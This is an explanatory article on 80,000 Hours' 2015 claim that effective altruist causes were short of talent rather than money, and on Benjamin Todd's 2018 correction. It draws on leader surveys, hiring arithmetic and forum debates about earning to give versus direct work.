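# Benjamin Todd's 2018 correction of 80,000 Hours' "talent gap" message

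## What 80,000 Hours claimed in 2015

80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, uses "talent gap" to mean a shortage of suitable workers in a field that could pay for them. Its co-founder, Benjamin Todd, promoted the idea in a November 2015 article. He told readers who wanted to do good that they thought too much about raising money and too little about which people were missing. In November 2018 he published a correction, *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, which lists nine misconceptions about the phrase. The practical question is whether someone who cares about a problem such as AI safety should work on it or earn money and pay others to.

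Both texts come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in July 2011 to apply that approach to careers (the name is the rough length of a working life in hours). Todd is now its president, according to the publisher of his 2026 book *80,000 Hours*. According to the EA Forum's entry *80,000 Hours*, the organisation in its early years put great emphasis on earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. The alternative is direct work, which means working on the problem oneself, in research, policy, a charity or a company.

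The emphasis had already shifted by July 2015, when 80,000 Hours (2015) published a straw poll of four staff members on what share of altruistic graduates open to any career should aim to earn to give in the long term. Their answers ranged from 10 to 20 per cent, and Todd's was the highest. MacAskill, who ran the poll, said one reason was that effective altruist organisations were reporting more trouble finding talent than money. He also regretted how he had first presented earning to give, because people had remembered it so much better than the rest of the advice.

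Peter Hurford, who later helped lead the movement's annual survey, disagreed. In August, Hurford suggested in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give long term* that the share should be 50 per cent for the movement as a whole, and perhaps as much as 80. The Against Malaria Foundation had two full-time staff and could use about $5 million more, or $2.5 million per employee. At $9,500 a year, Hurford's lowest figure for the average gift of someone earning to give, it would take 263 donors to provide $2.5 million. Even if donors paid only for salaries, 15 per cent looked too low. At $50,000 per worker, 15 donors supporting 85 workers would each have to give about $283,000 a year (Hurford put it at over $330,000), but the averages in the surveys Hurford cited were all under $20,000.

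On 27 November 2015 Todd published *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. Part of it argued that whether donating or direct work looks better depends on which organisation the comparison starts from. GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, had picked the Against Malaria Foundation because it needed a lot of money and few people, so a calculation based on that charity was bound to favour donating. The same reasoning favoured direct work when applied to GiveWell itself or to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, neither of which needed much extra money. Todd thought the movement tended to look for funding gaps because it began with people asking how to spend money well.

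### The definition

Todd defined a cause as constrained by talent of type X if adding a paid worker with X would produce much more progress than adding money equal to that worker's salary. A cause is funding constrained when lack of money is its main limit. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site on the movement's ideas, illustrates the difference with two organisations of ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable. The other has under $1 million, which barely covers its costs, and has had good applicants it could not afford to hire.

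Todd claimed that in some fields, money equal to a worker's salary is not enough to hire one, because a funder may have to offer unusually high pay or wait a long time while new people train. If that money were always enough, the two sides of the definition would be equal and there could be no talent gap. He granted that some exchange rate between money and talent always exists. A sceptic can reply that employers who complain of a talent gap are simply paying too little, a suggestion that Effective Altruism Concepts credits to Vipul Naik.

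Todd also defined talent constraint for economists, using elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1 per cent. A cause is talent constrained when its elasticity with respect to talent X is much higher than its elasticity with respect to the money that would hire X at market rates. Suppose a research field has 20 researchers on $100,000 each, a payroll of $2 million. Hiring two more researchers (10 per cent extra) raises its output by 8 per cent, so the elasticity is 0.8. If the field instead gets an extra $200,000 (also 10 per cent) but nobody suitable applies, it spends the money on travel and computers, and output rises by 1 per cent, an elasticity of 0.1. One more researcher therefore adds 4 per cent to the field's output, compared with 0.5 per cent for one researcher's salary. For a charity that hands out bed nets, the elasticity with respect to money might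 well be the higher of the two.

Balance sheets don't show such elasticities, so Todd proposed asking the leaders of a cause how they would trade extra funding against potential hires, the approach that 80,000 Hours' employer surveys later took. For a review of careers in biomedical research, 80,000 Hours had already asked four professors how much money per year they would give up to gain an "especially good researcher". Two gave figures in the millions, and the lowest answer was about £100,000. Todd took this as a sign of talent constraint but acknowledged many complications. One is that the question asked about an outstanding colleague, so the answers are weak evidence of what an ordinary good graduate would be worth to the professors.

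### AI safety as a case

Todd thought AI safety, research on how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, was one of the causes already shorter of talent than of money. He wrote that the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had recently raised large academic grants but might not find enough talented researchers to fill the posts. He cited Elon Musk's $10 million donation, which Galef (2015) had announced that January in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that was to distribute it. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, had added $1 million, which Todd said was what it judged the remaining high-quality proposals needed. He knew of other major funders, including billionaires, who wanted to fund safety researchers but thought there were too few. He thought raising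 salaries would not help much, since the skills take many years to gain and few people were interested in the work. Some funders doubted that the research could make any progress, so someone would first have to demonstrate it to them. Todd noted that earlier efforts to do so had brought in much more money.

Open Philanthropy plays a large part in the argument. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, and said in the announcement that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd estimated that about 60 per cent of the money the movement gave each year went through Open Philanthropy.

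The grant that Todd rounded to $1 million, which Open Philanthropy put at $1,186,000, only partly supports his account. The Future of Life Institute had offered about $6 million of Musk's gift in a first round, which drew nearly 300 applicants, and Open Philanthropy's staff concluded that promising proposals would fail for lack of funds. So this part of the field was short of money for some months in 2015. One grant then covered every proposal that the review panel had judged strongest, as we would expect if Todd was right that funding gaps are the easy kind to fill. But the staff also suspected that small budgets had helped to drive away some strong applicants from leading institutions, and that this was perhaps part of the reason why few of the winning proposals were on topics such as deep learning, so more money might have attracted some more talent. Todd named none of the waiting billionaires,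 so readers had to take his word for them.

### Why the gap was supposed to widen

Todd expected the imbalance to grow over the next two to five years, mostly because more funding was already on its way. Open Philanthropy might eventually give away up to $8 billion. It was making grants of several tens of millions a year and seemed to be planning for hundreds of millions within a couple of years. Giving away $8 billion would require grants on that scale, because the money would earn $400 million a year at a 5 per cent return, and spending down the principal over 40 years would add another $200 million a year.

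In support, Todd quoted Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who had written ten days earlier that he expected giving "to rise sharply in the next year or two" (*Should the Open Philanthropy Project be Recommending More/Larger Grants?*, 2015). Good Ventures had given only about $23 million in 2014 to GiveWell's top charities and on Open Philanthropy's recommendations combined. Karnofsky's explanation fits Todd's thesis well, since he said Open Philanthropy was concentrating on finding and testing staff it could trust with large sums. His longer-term forecast fits less well. He saw a good chance that within five to ten years there would be more giving opportunities than money to fund them, while Todd speculated that talent might remain the tighter constraint. Both men were right about near-term growth. In 2021, 80,000 Hours put Open Philanthropy's grants at around $30 million a year in 2014–2015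 and $200–300 million by 2017.

The other source of money was the earning-to-give community, whose donations Todd expected to rise about tenfold in the next couple of years because many of its members had very high earning potential and had only just started work. 80,000 Hours had reasoned this way before. Its *How much do people pursuing earning to give actually give?* estimated that the organisation had caused £50,000 of donations over three years and would cause £500,000 over the next three, as more of the community found jobs and salaries rose. A follow-up, *How many extra donations have we caused?*, found that yearly donations had risen by 50 per cent, or perhaps doubled, allowing for one donor whose figures were missing, while the amount the group intended to give over the coming three years had more than tripled.

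They seem to have gone on doing so. *EA donations* (2016) quotes the movement's 2015 survey, in which 316 people on an earning-to-give path reported donating $2.7 million in 2014. Thomas (2017), in *EA Survey 2017 Series*, reported $4.2 million for 2015 and $5.7 million for 2016 from 405 such people. The total roughly doubled in two years, but part of the increase comes from the larger sample. These surveys are imprecise because people choose whether to answer and a few rich donors dominate the totals. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* found a much higher total for 2017, but 0.7 per cent of donors had given 57 per cent of it, so a few missing respondents could change the result substantially. Still, nothing in the figures comes near a tenfold increase, and 80,000 Hours later estimated that donations from all the movement's donors, including Open Philanthropy, grew only 2.6-fold over five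 years.

Todd could see nothing that would expand direct work as quickly as these two streams of money were growing. People already in it would gain experience and learn to handle bigger budgets. Newcomers would need time to learn the skills and earn enough trust to be funded, and organisations would need time to make room for them. Here too, events did not match the forecast neatly. In the 2021 review, Todd recalled thinking that the number of people might have been catching up with the amount of money between 2017 and 2019.

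Todd's most general argument is in a footnote, which he labelled especially uncertain. It rests on the principal–agent problem in economics. If you pay someone who does not share your aims to do work you cannot easily monitor, you have little assurance of getting what you wanted. Todd's example was a donor who hires ordinary computer scientists, indifferent to existential risk, to study the dangers of AI. The questions are vague, the donor cannot tell from day to day whether the researchers are making progress, and the researchers may struggle even to guess which lines of work the donor would find important. In practice, only people who care deeply about the subject are worth hiring. Once a donor has funded all of them, the donor can either give up on work that is hard to monitor, such as research and advocacy, or pay far more to keep the incentives aligned. Either way, money buys less, and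 one more trusted, skilled person is worth much more than the money for one more salary. Bed nets and cash transfers avoid the problem because a donor can check what happened.

In this footnote, the shortage is of commitment and trust as much as ability. A brilliant computer scientist who lacks the commitment does not narrow the gap.

### The advice and its limits

Todd therefore recommended less earning to give and more direct work, including advocacy, research and entrepreneurship. He suspected that too many people were aiming to earn to give. He also wanted fewer new fundraising projects, and more people exploring fields the movement knew little about, such as foreign policy, China and the American military. He still thought earning to give was promising for people who were well suited to a very high-paying job such as quantitative trading, deeply unsure which cause to support, or already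 pursuing it and doing well.

Todd set several limits on the claim. His article was for readers who already believed they could do substantially more good than by sending cash to the world's poorest people, through GiveDirectly, for instance. Cash transfers can absorb huge sums, so for anyone who ranks them first, funding is the main problem. Among the causes the movement favoured, the chief exception was ending factory farming. Jon Bockman of Animal Charity Evaluators had told Todd that vegan advocacy groups had plenty of keen volunteers but not enough money to hire them. Todd also conceded that giving money has advantages. Anyone can fill a funding gap, whereas only people with the right skill can fill a talent gap. People can also give a tenth or a third of their income, but would find it hard to give a cause 30 per cent of their working time.

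That last concession follows from the definition, which means nothing until someone specifies X. Todd did so at length. For global catastrophic risks alone, he listed a need for scientists who understand bioengineering, policy experts, people who know the American military, climate scientists for work on geoengineering, AI risk researchers, and managers and operations staff for AI safety institutes. But neither the article's title nor the phrase "talent gap" specifies X, so a reader who remembered only those could suppose that any talented person would do. 80,000 Hours placed a warning above the title in April 2019.

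## What the November 2018 post changed and what it kept

On 12 November 2018, 80,000 Hours published Todd's correction under the line "If you have a 'tool gap', it really matters which tool." Todd wrote that confusion about the phrase "talent gap" had been growing since 2015 and that this was "partly our fault". He gave what he called a rough list of nine misconceptions. Three are about what the term means, two are about where it applies, three are conclusions people had wrongly drawn from it, and the last is about how fast shortages change.

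Readers had been pressing for a correction like this. In October 80,000 Hours had tried to explain, in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*, why those organisations were not hiring faster. One commenter argued that "talent constrained" was not used in the same way as "funding constrained", since a charity is called funding constrained only if it could use more money, yet organisations that were turning away good applicants called themselves talent constrained. The commenter thought their real constraint was the capacity to take people on. In the same thread 80,000 Hours announced a post on whether to phase such expressions out.

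### Skills in place of talent

Todd's main point was that a field rarely lacks talent in general. It lacks people with particular skills and traits, and "talent constrained" had become shorthand for that narrower need. 80,000 Hours gave work on the development of AI as its example, and named four kinds of people the field was short of:

- Machine learning researchers who understand AI safety and the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the aims we intend), especially those able to do field-defining work.
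- Operations staff who can run an academic institute or a non-profit of under 50 people, and who understand the long-term issues around AI.
- Strategy and policy researchers who can do "disentanglement research", which means sorting vague, tangled questions into ones that other people can study, in a field with no agreed concepts or methods.
- Policy experts who have the career capital (the skills, credentials and contacts) to get influential government posts, and who know about AI and are dedicated to the issue.

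Each of these descriptions combines several requirements, and each requirement reduces the number of people who qualify. Suppose 2,000 people have the technical ability that a field needs, a tenth of them care about AI safety, and a tenth of those can lead original research. That leaves 20 people. If the field has money for 30 such posts, ten stay empty, and an employer would give up a great deal for another qualified candidate. The other 1,980 people can't fill these posts, though there would be no shortage if the posts required only technical ability. Todd concluded that a talent gap may be evidence that most people can't easily contribute, which is close to the opposite of what many readers had taken from the phrase. He also disliked the suggestion that anyone who fails to get a job in the field must lack talent.

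Todd proposed that people look for a field's bottleneck, the resource it most needs to progress, and then for the skills that would relieve it. He listed eight possible bottlenecks, including funding, new ideas, political capital, coordination and management.

80,000 Hours' surveys of leaders in the movement only partly support the stress on specific skills. In *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), leaders most often said that the movement as a whole would need policy experts, operations staff and people with machine learning expertise, which matches Todd's profiles well. But when asked how they decided whom to hire, they ranked general mental ability, fit with the team and good judgement above specific skills, which surprised 80,000 Hours. In the previous year's survey, *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism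 community?* (2017), leaders had most often asked for good calibration, wide knowledge and the ability to work out what is important. 80,000 Hours admitted that such descriptions came close to saying "we want really smart people". Perhaps employers select for judgement among applicants who already have the required skill. That would make sense for a machine learning post, but less so for strategy research, where the ability to bring order to an unformed field is hard to tell apart from judgement and general ability.

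In *The career and the community* (2019), Richard Ngo worried that people would misread "skills-constrained" as they had misread "talent-constrained". His example was CSET, a policy research centre headed by Jason Matheny. Matheny and his team had excellent networks and credentials and knew how American politics works. Ngo thought these seemed as important as their skills, and a graduate who had heard only of a "skill gap" might neglect them. Todd's fourth profile does mention career capital, so the objection applies more to his headline than to his examples. But Ngo's argument was about headlines, because 80,000 Hours' phrases had already spread much more widely than its explanations of them.

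### Competing definitions

Todd still allowed one general use of the term "talent constrained". 80,000 Hours and other organisations sometimes used it to describe an organisation where someone who could take a reasonably important job would typically contribute more to the organisation by taking that job than by earning to give.

The 2015 definition applied to a whole cause and a stated type of talent, and it compared a worker with funding equal to their salary. The 2018 definition applies to a single organisation, specifies no type of talent, and compares the worker with what they could donate. If a charity would pay someone $60,000 a year and that person could otherwise give it $15,000, the 2015 definition compares the hire with $60,000 of funding, and the 2018 definition compares it with $15,000. The later test is easier to pass for most people because, as Hurford had pointed out, typical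 donations are far smaller than a salary. It is much harder for a trader who could donate half a million. Todd thought the 2018 definition could be useful, but he advised people who meant this claim to state it in full.

Todd himself pointed out a flaw in this definition in a footnote. One organisation most needs a chief operating officer, and another most needs a lead community organiser. Neither is very short of money, and the two hires would add equal value, but only the best candidates for the operations job could earn a lot elsewhere. If each hire adds $400,000 of value a year, and the operations chief could instead donate $200,000 and the organiser $5,000, then taking the job beats donating by $200,000 for the operations chief and $395,000 for the organiser. The definition makes the second organisation look far more talent constrained only because its candidates would earn little in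 business. Todd agreed that this wouldn't make much sense.

When 80,000 Hours copied the post to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the movement, Jon Behar objected in a comment that the definition invites confusion. He argued the point at length in *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*. Behar would call an organisation talent constrained if it lacks the people it needs, or can't hire them reasonably easily, "despite offering competitive compensation". This is closer to how most people would understand the term, and it works for any role, including community organiser. Under this definition, an employer also can't blame a talent shortage for problems caused by low pay. Behar imagines a candidate who could earn $75,000 at another non-profit or $150,000 in business, and suggests opening with an offer of about $100,000.

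Behar's version is also imprecise. "Competitive" could mean competitive with business, with other non-profits or with other effective altruist organisations, and Behar wanted to survey employers on all three. Behar also asked readers to help define "reasonably easily". Todd and Behar would both see a talent constraint in a field where even market pay attracts nobody, but they would disagree about an organisation that pays well below the market and struggles to hire.

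### Talent gaps and funding gaps together

Two more of Todd's corrections deal with the supposed choice between people and money. Bottlenecks are a matter of degree, so donations usually still help a field even when its worst shortage is of a particular skill. Todd said 80,000 Hours had not yet worked out how to get people who might fit an important job to consider it seriously before earning to give, without suggesting to everyone else that donations do little good.

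An organisation can also be short of both skills and money, or of neither. One with a simple, scalable model that needs many expensive specialists may lack both. Several organisations in the 2018 survey reported neither shortage, and Todd explained that a lack of management capacity or of insight into what to do next can hold an organisation back instead. But he thought that, all else equal, more funding makes hiring more of a bottleneck.

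Behar accepted that an organisation can have a funding gap, a talent gap, both or neither, but thought that "not opposites" missed how often funding gaps cause talent gaps, because an organisation without money pays badly and so can't hire. Behar and Todd can both be right. New money worsens the shortage of candidates if an employer spends it on creating posts, but may ease the shortage if the employer spends it on better pay.

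### Different causes, different gaps

Six months before the correction, Kat Spartz made a related criticism in *“EA” doesn’t have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps* (2018), arguing that people were disagreeing because they spoke of the movement as a whole. Spartz estimated that global poverty charities needed about $86 million more, but only about ten more people from within the movement, since they hired outside it for many roles. Raising that money would take 1,720 donors each giving half of a $100,000 salary. AI had a small funding gap and needed about 50 people, while animal charities needed more than 100. Spartz was not very confident in these numbers, especially the one for AI.

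The comments show how much such estimates depend on the level one looks at. One reader pointed out that a shortage of 50 is large if the whole AI safety community has about 50 people. Another said the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which works partly on AI, was short of money. A third made the same argument as Behar, suspecting that animal charities lacked talent largely because they paid so poorly.

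In his post, Todd accepts Spartz's main claim. He wrote that each problem area has its own bottlenecks, so calling the whole community skill constrained can mislead people. Global health was much shorter of money than work on global catastrophic risks was, which made earning to give relatively more attractive for people who prioritized global health. He did not estimate the size of any gap, but the AI profiles are more specific than anything in Spartz's post, which gives one headcount per cause and says only briefly what sort of people are missing.

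In another comment under Spartz's post, a reader objected that the whole debate was about organisations that call themselves effective altruist. The reader said that someone worried about poverty might do better to train as a development economist, and that the world could use more than ten of those. Todd made the same correction in November, saying that people acted as if the main alternative to earning to give were a job at an effective altruist non-profit, when academia, policy and relevant companies could absorb far more people. This fits well with the 2018 survey, in which 23 respondents named policy experts as a need of the movement and only 7 as a need of their own organisation.

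### What a shortage does not imply

An employer may value its recent hires highly without wanting to hire more people now, because searching for and training someone new takes time and may fail. Todd therefore warned that the large sums leaders said they would give up to keep recent staff did not prove that hiring was their priority.

A shortage also doesn't make jobs easy to get. Todd supposed that a typical application process accepts between 1 and 10 per cent of applicants. An employer three times as keen to hire as the average would then accept between 3 and 30 per cent, and still reject at least 70 per cent. This assumes that the number of applicants stays the same. If news of the shortage attracts three times as many applicants, the acceptance rate falls back to its original level. Todd gave clean meat (meat grown from cells) as his example of a field with few openings for most people,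 since it seemed to need outstanding scientists above all.

Todd suggested that organisations publish their ratios of applicants to hires. Commenters on the 80,000 Hours cross-post disagreed about whether this would help. One imagined 1,000 people applying for 50 posts a year, and said that anyone who knew this would be wise to look elsewhere as well. Another replied that such ratios are a poor guide to how strong an applicant has to be, since Walmart in Washington accepted about 2.6 per cent of applicants for jobs that don't require rare skills. Todd also worried about people ruling themselves out of jobs that would have suited them, which he saw often, and he was unsure whether organisations should encourage more applications or fewer.

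A skill can also be in short supply when many people seem to have it. Jeff Kaufman described this among programmers in *Simultaneous Shortage and Oversupply* (2019). OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches AI safety, were advertising for software engineers, and such jobs tended to stay open for a long time. Yet in Kaufman's email survey of 40 people, mostly engineers, 30 per cent wanted to switch to more valuable work and another 40 per cent might. A very high hiring bar could explain this, which would fit Todd's account, but Kaufman knew engineers at Google, which is also hard to get into, who were looking to switch. Kaufman's other guesses included location, pay, reluctance to take risks with a young family, and good candidates who underrate themselves. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a more precise list of skills would not have matched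 everyone to a job.

The remaining inference, which an economist would draw, is that an employer who cannot hire should pay more. Todd replied with some arithmetic. Suppose an organisation has ten staff on equal pay and raises its salary offer by 10 per cent to attract one more person. To be fair to its existing staff, it raises everyone's pay by the same percentage. The new hire then costs 1.1 times the old salary and the ten rises add another 1.0, for a total of 2.1 salaries. With 30 staff, the total would be 4.1. If the same rise attracted three people, each would cost only about 1.4.

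An employer who values the next hire at several times a salary should be willing to pay double, so the calculation alone is not enough to answer the sceptic. Todd also pointed to the time that training takes (which he had already stressed in 2015), the cost of searching, and the many candidates who care more about other things than money. He added that high salaries may attract people for the wrong reasons or look bad in public. He called the debate particularly complicated, and said organisations should seriously consider raising pay for a role they can't fill.

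80,000 Hours had asked leaders about pay in its 2017 survey, and their answers varied widely. By Behar's count, about a third worried about having to raise existing salaries. One thought higher pay would do little to attract the best candidates because they were also the most altruistic. Behar thought this confused willingness to work for little with suitability for the job. Experienced people usually give up more income to take these jobs and are more likely to have children and mortgages, so low pay puts them off most. Most of Todd's AI profiles call for experienced people, so Behar's argument is hard to dismiss for AI safety.

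A Forum commenter added that small organisations suffer when large ones raise pay, because applicants come to expect the same pay everywhere. 80,000 Hours put a sentence about this in the original post, then removed it. It explained that it had worried about the effect but had not used it to set its own salaries, and did not recommend that others do so.

### How quickly a shortage can pass

Todd's last point was that bottlenecks can change fast. Some jobs that would have been hard to fill two years earlier had just attracted so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart. Organisations were also getting better at absorbing new staff. Both changes could ease some of the shortages.

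There were earlier examples. According to 80,000 Hours, organisations badly wanted web developers in 2016, but a year later web development was near the bottom of the list. Todd had made an exception for factory farming in 2015. A commenter on Spartz's post recalled that by September 2017 Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare grants, thought even factory farming had become shorter of talent than of money, largely because Open Philanthropy had entered the field.

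This matters for career planning because employers tend to talk about their needs over the next year or so, while a student choosing what to study has to guess what a field will need in 5 to 20 years.

### What 80,000 Hours kept

The correction kept the central recommendation. 80,000 Hours still believed that many of its top problem areas were badly short of specific skills, and still attributed this to the arrival of large funders from 2014 on, above all Open Philanthropy. Todd thought that people who were a good fit for jobs requiring those skills should usually make such jobs their first priority, and should rarely put earning to give first.

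The post gave everyone else plainer advice than before. Todd wrote that the priority problems "aren't 'talent constrained' in general" and that the priority paths, the short list of careers 80,000 Hours recommended most strongly, required a fairly narrow set of skills. People without those skills could do a lot of good by earning to give or building career capital.

Todd ended with six steps for readers. He advised them to list jobs that would relieve an important bottleneck, including jobs outside effective altruist organisations. They should then see whether any might suit them and, if none does, consider other problems, other bottlenecks or earning to give. The next step is to test their fit in ways that take little time or money, for instance by talking to a few people or sending an application. If the results are promising, they should try the path for some years, then continue if it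 goes well and change if it does not. They should keep a good backup plan throughout, because any of these options could easily fail.

### A change of view or of wording

Todd presented the post mainly as a clarification. He wrote that the more precise notion of skill constraints was already a big part of the reasoning behind 80,000 Hours' advice, although "we haven't successfully communicated it to this point". His earlier writing is good evidence for this. The 2015 definition already depended on a stated type of talent, and the article listed needs that overlap with the four AI profiles and said that many causes lack both money and talent. A comment of 22 May 2018 under Spartz's post, apparently by Todd because a later reply addresses him, says that it is more precise to talk about particular types of talent. It also says that people in the movement can generally do more through direct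 work than by earning to give.

Other parts of the post seem to go beyond rewording. In 2015 Todd expected the imbalance between people and money to grow, but by 2018 he thought some of the shortages might be easing. He had also proposed asking leaders how they would trade money against hires, and now he warned against reading too much into their answers. The 2015 article has almost nothing on the odds of getting a job in a field that is short of people, whereas the 2018 post returns to them repeatedly and mentions a backup plan in four places. A graduate deciding whether to leave a good job needed to know about those odds above all, and could not have worked them out from even a careful reading of the 2015 definition.

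Todd barely changed his account of what the top fields lacked, but he changed his advice a good deal on how much any one reader should stake on filling the gap. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours placed a warning above the 2015 article and both surveys. It says that the organisation now thinks it is much more useful to talk about specific skills, and that the older pages may mislead anyone who reads them without the correction.

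## What employers' answers and applicants' results showed

Two kinds of evidence about the talent gap seemed to conflict by the time Todd warned against reading too much into leaders' answers. Leaders told 80,000 Hours that they would need hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars to make up for losing a recent hire, but organisations like theirs were rejecting applicants with excellent degrees and a strong commitment to the movement.

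### The leader surveys

80,000 Hours collected answers from 38 people in 2017, mostly at a forum for the movement's leaders in Oakland that August, and from 37 people in 2018, mostly in June. It wanted at least one person from every organisation founded by committed effective altruists that had full-time staff. The 2018 respondents included four from Open Philanthropy, three from 80,000 Hours itself, and one each from DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Another 18 people did not reply. Neither survey included the Against Malaria Foundation, Hurford's example of a charity that needed money far more than staff.

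80,000 Hours asked leaders in 2018 to imagine that a typical recent hire had to stop working, "for you or anyone", for the next three years. It then asked how much money they would need to receive immediately to make up for the loss. Typical junior hires were research assistants and events organisers, and typical senior hires were directors of research or operations.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
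| Senior hire, median | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Senior hire, mean | $8,200,000 | $7,400,000 |
| Senior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $500,000 to $19,000,000 | $380,000 to $20,000,000 |
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, mean | $1,300,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Junior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $30,000 to $1,000,000 | $60,000 to $3,210,000 |

Spread over three years, the 2018 medians equal $1 million a year for a senior hire and $150,000 a year for a junior one. Hurford had cited average donations of under $20,000 a year for people earning to give. Anyone with a job offer who took the survey at face value would have found it easy to choose the job over earning to give.

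80,000 Hours called the two years' answers "very similar", although the senior median had tripled and the junior median had risen by 80 per cent. That is fair for the senior figures as a whole, since the mean fell slightly and the extremes barely moved. Only about 25 people answered each question, and their answers varied enormously, so a few different respondents could shift the median a long way. The wording had also changed. In 2017 leaders had to imagine that the person had been unavailable to hire for a further three years, so they could have picked someone else at the time. In 2018 they had to imagine losing someone already trained, which may have pushed the answers up.

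Leaders' answers to other questions also suggested that talent was scarcer than funding, but less strongly. In 2018, they rated their organisations, on average, 2.8 for talent constraint and 1.5 for funding constraint on a scale from 0 to 4. Eighteen leaders estimated in 2017 how much more good their organisations would do over three years with twice the funding or twice the pool of applicants. The averages were 36 per cent for funding and 48 per cent for applicants, so they expected extra money to help considerably too.

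In 2018, 80,000 Hours also asked how much Open Philanthropy should pay to immediately add someone to the community who could get a technical AI safety research job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were $350,000 and $8.2 million. For someone who could get a job in AI strategy research, the median was $1.43 million.

These sums are for a person who can already get the job, and a student considering the path doesn't know whether they will be able to. If the student has a one in twenty chance of reaching that standard, the expected value is $125,000, before subtracting the cost of training or the value of whatever else the student might have done. Respondents also had to guess what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have thought of grants to similar work that year, and others of a global health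 grant thirty years away, which they might have been much more willing to give up.

### Past hires and future hires

The figures for junior and senior staff are flawed because the question was about hires who had already proved successful, so the answers leave out the work and risk of finding another. 80,000 Hours tried to explain this in its October post on why organisations were not hiring faster. Much of the work of hiring falls on senior staff, who must also learn how far to trust a newcomer. One bad hire can demoralise a team and undo the work of several good ones.

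80,000 Hours added that small organisations can absorb only so many newcomers. If one with 20 staff decides to grow by no more than 15 per cent a year, it has three openings, however many good people apply. An outstanding candidate is worth a great deal to it, but it still has to turn down the fourth-best. The organisations in the survey had fewer than 30 staff each, and 80,000 Hours estimated that together they had hired about 30 to 50 people over the previous year.

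The staff member who wrote the question defended it in the comments, saying that leaders can judge a past hire more reliably than they can forecast a future one. But they conceded that the framing was "probably a mistake", because the two values differ much more than most readers understood. Hurford thought asking about future hires would have been far more informative. So did the commenter who had argued that the real limit was organisations' capacity to take people on. *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* (2020), an essay by a disappointed reader of 80,000 Hours, identifies this commenter as Joel.

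80,000 Hours still thought the figures were most relevant to someone with a job offer who was deciding whether to earn to give instead. A commenter called Alex objected that, at that point, the organisation still has to train the person, build trust and risk a poor fit, none of which a donation involves. Alex argued that each reason hiring is difficult is therefore also a reason to donate. 80,000 Hours replied that organisations have borne about half the burden of hiring by the time they make an offer, and that spending a donation on new staff brings the same burden. Alex doubted that organisations growing slowly on purpose would spend extra donations on hiring, since they could raise salaries or pass the money on to other projects.

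Todd answered with a simple model in which an organisation spends $1 million a year and produces $10 million of value. One more hire might add $1 million, only a tenth more, so managers could reasonably have better things to do than recruit. Yet the hire would still do more good there than by earning to give. Alex objected that Todd had left out the value of the managers' time. If they could have produced $950,000 by doing something else, the new hire adds only $50,000, and a person who could donate $100,000 should turn the job down.

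Todd accepted that hiring costs count against these jobs but did not think they were the main reason for the high figures. He very roughly estimated that hiring someone takes a month of senior staff time, worth five months of a junior employee's time. That reduces the value of a junior hire over three years by 5/36, or 14 per cent, which would lower the 2018 median from $450,000 to about $390,000. By this estimate, the flaw in the question is modest. It is much more serious if new hires need a lot of training and supervision that leaders forgot to subtract, but nobody in the exchange had data on that.

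Another commenter, Greg, thought the confusion came from treating senior and junior jobs alike. In his view, organisations focused on the long-term future would take almost anyone who could run a research group or manage operations, and such people add little to existing managers' load. Junior jobs had more talented candidates than places, and one manager can't train dozens of people at a time. Greg imagined a 23-year-old management consultant who hears that good people are badly needed, gives up a promising career and becomes a "perennial applicant". The survey medians partly fit this distinction, since leaders in 2018 valued senior hires more than six times as highly as junior ones, though the junior figures were still high enough to attract someone like the consultant.

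### Employers who disagreed, and a partial retreat

Some employers did not see a shortage. In the comments on 80,000 Hours' *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (2018), Hurford reported no trouble finding junior staff for Rethink Priorities, Rethink Charity or Charity Science, and said they were turning down strong candidates for senior posts too. Hurford felt more limited by money, management capacity and a wish not to grow too quickly, and would not have given up hundreds of thousands of dollars for a good hire. Behar said that money was "overwhelmingly" the constraint at The Life You Can Save, which promotes giving to effective charities.

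Todd was surprised and suggested that Hurford should perhaps be choosier. Hurford saw large differences between candidates but thought many of the rejected ones would have been well worth hiring. The disagreement may have more to do with differences between organisations than with anyone's judgement. Large funders had already given plenty of money to several of the groups focused on the long-term future, and Hurford suspected that a broader range of causes might attract different and stronger applicants.

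80,000 Hours went further than the October post in its 2019 article *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, which offered four explanations for the high figures. The first was that the figures might be wrong. Most respondents seemed to have spent only a couple of minutes on their answers. Losing a colleague is easier to picture than all the ways an organisation would adapt, and leaders may also like to think well of their own hires. 80,000 Hours now thought it likely that mistakes had inflated the estimates, and recommended against relying on them in career decisions.

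One of the other explanations also makes the figures nearly useless for comparing a job with earning to give. An organisation that can raise money whenever it wants has little use for another donation, so it will name a huge sum for almost any member of staff. That sum mainly reflects how little the organisation needs the money, and a donor could give to another project that does need it.

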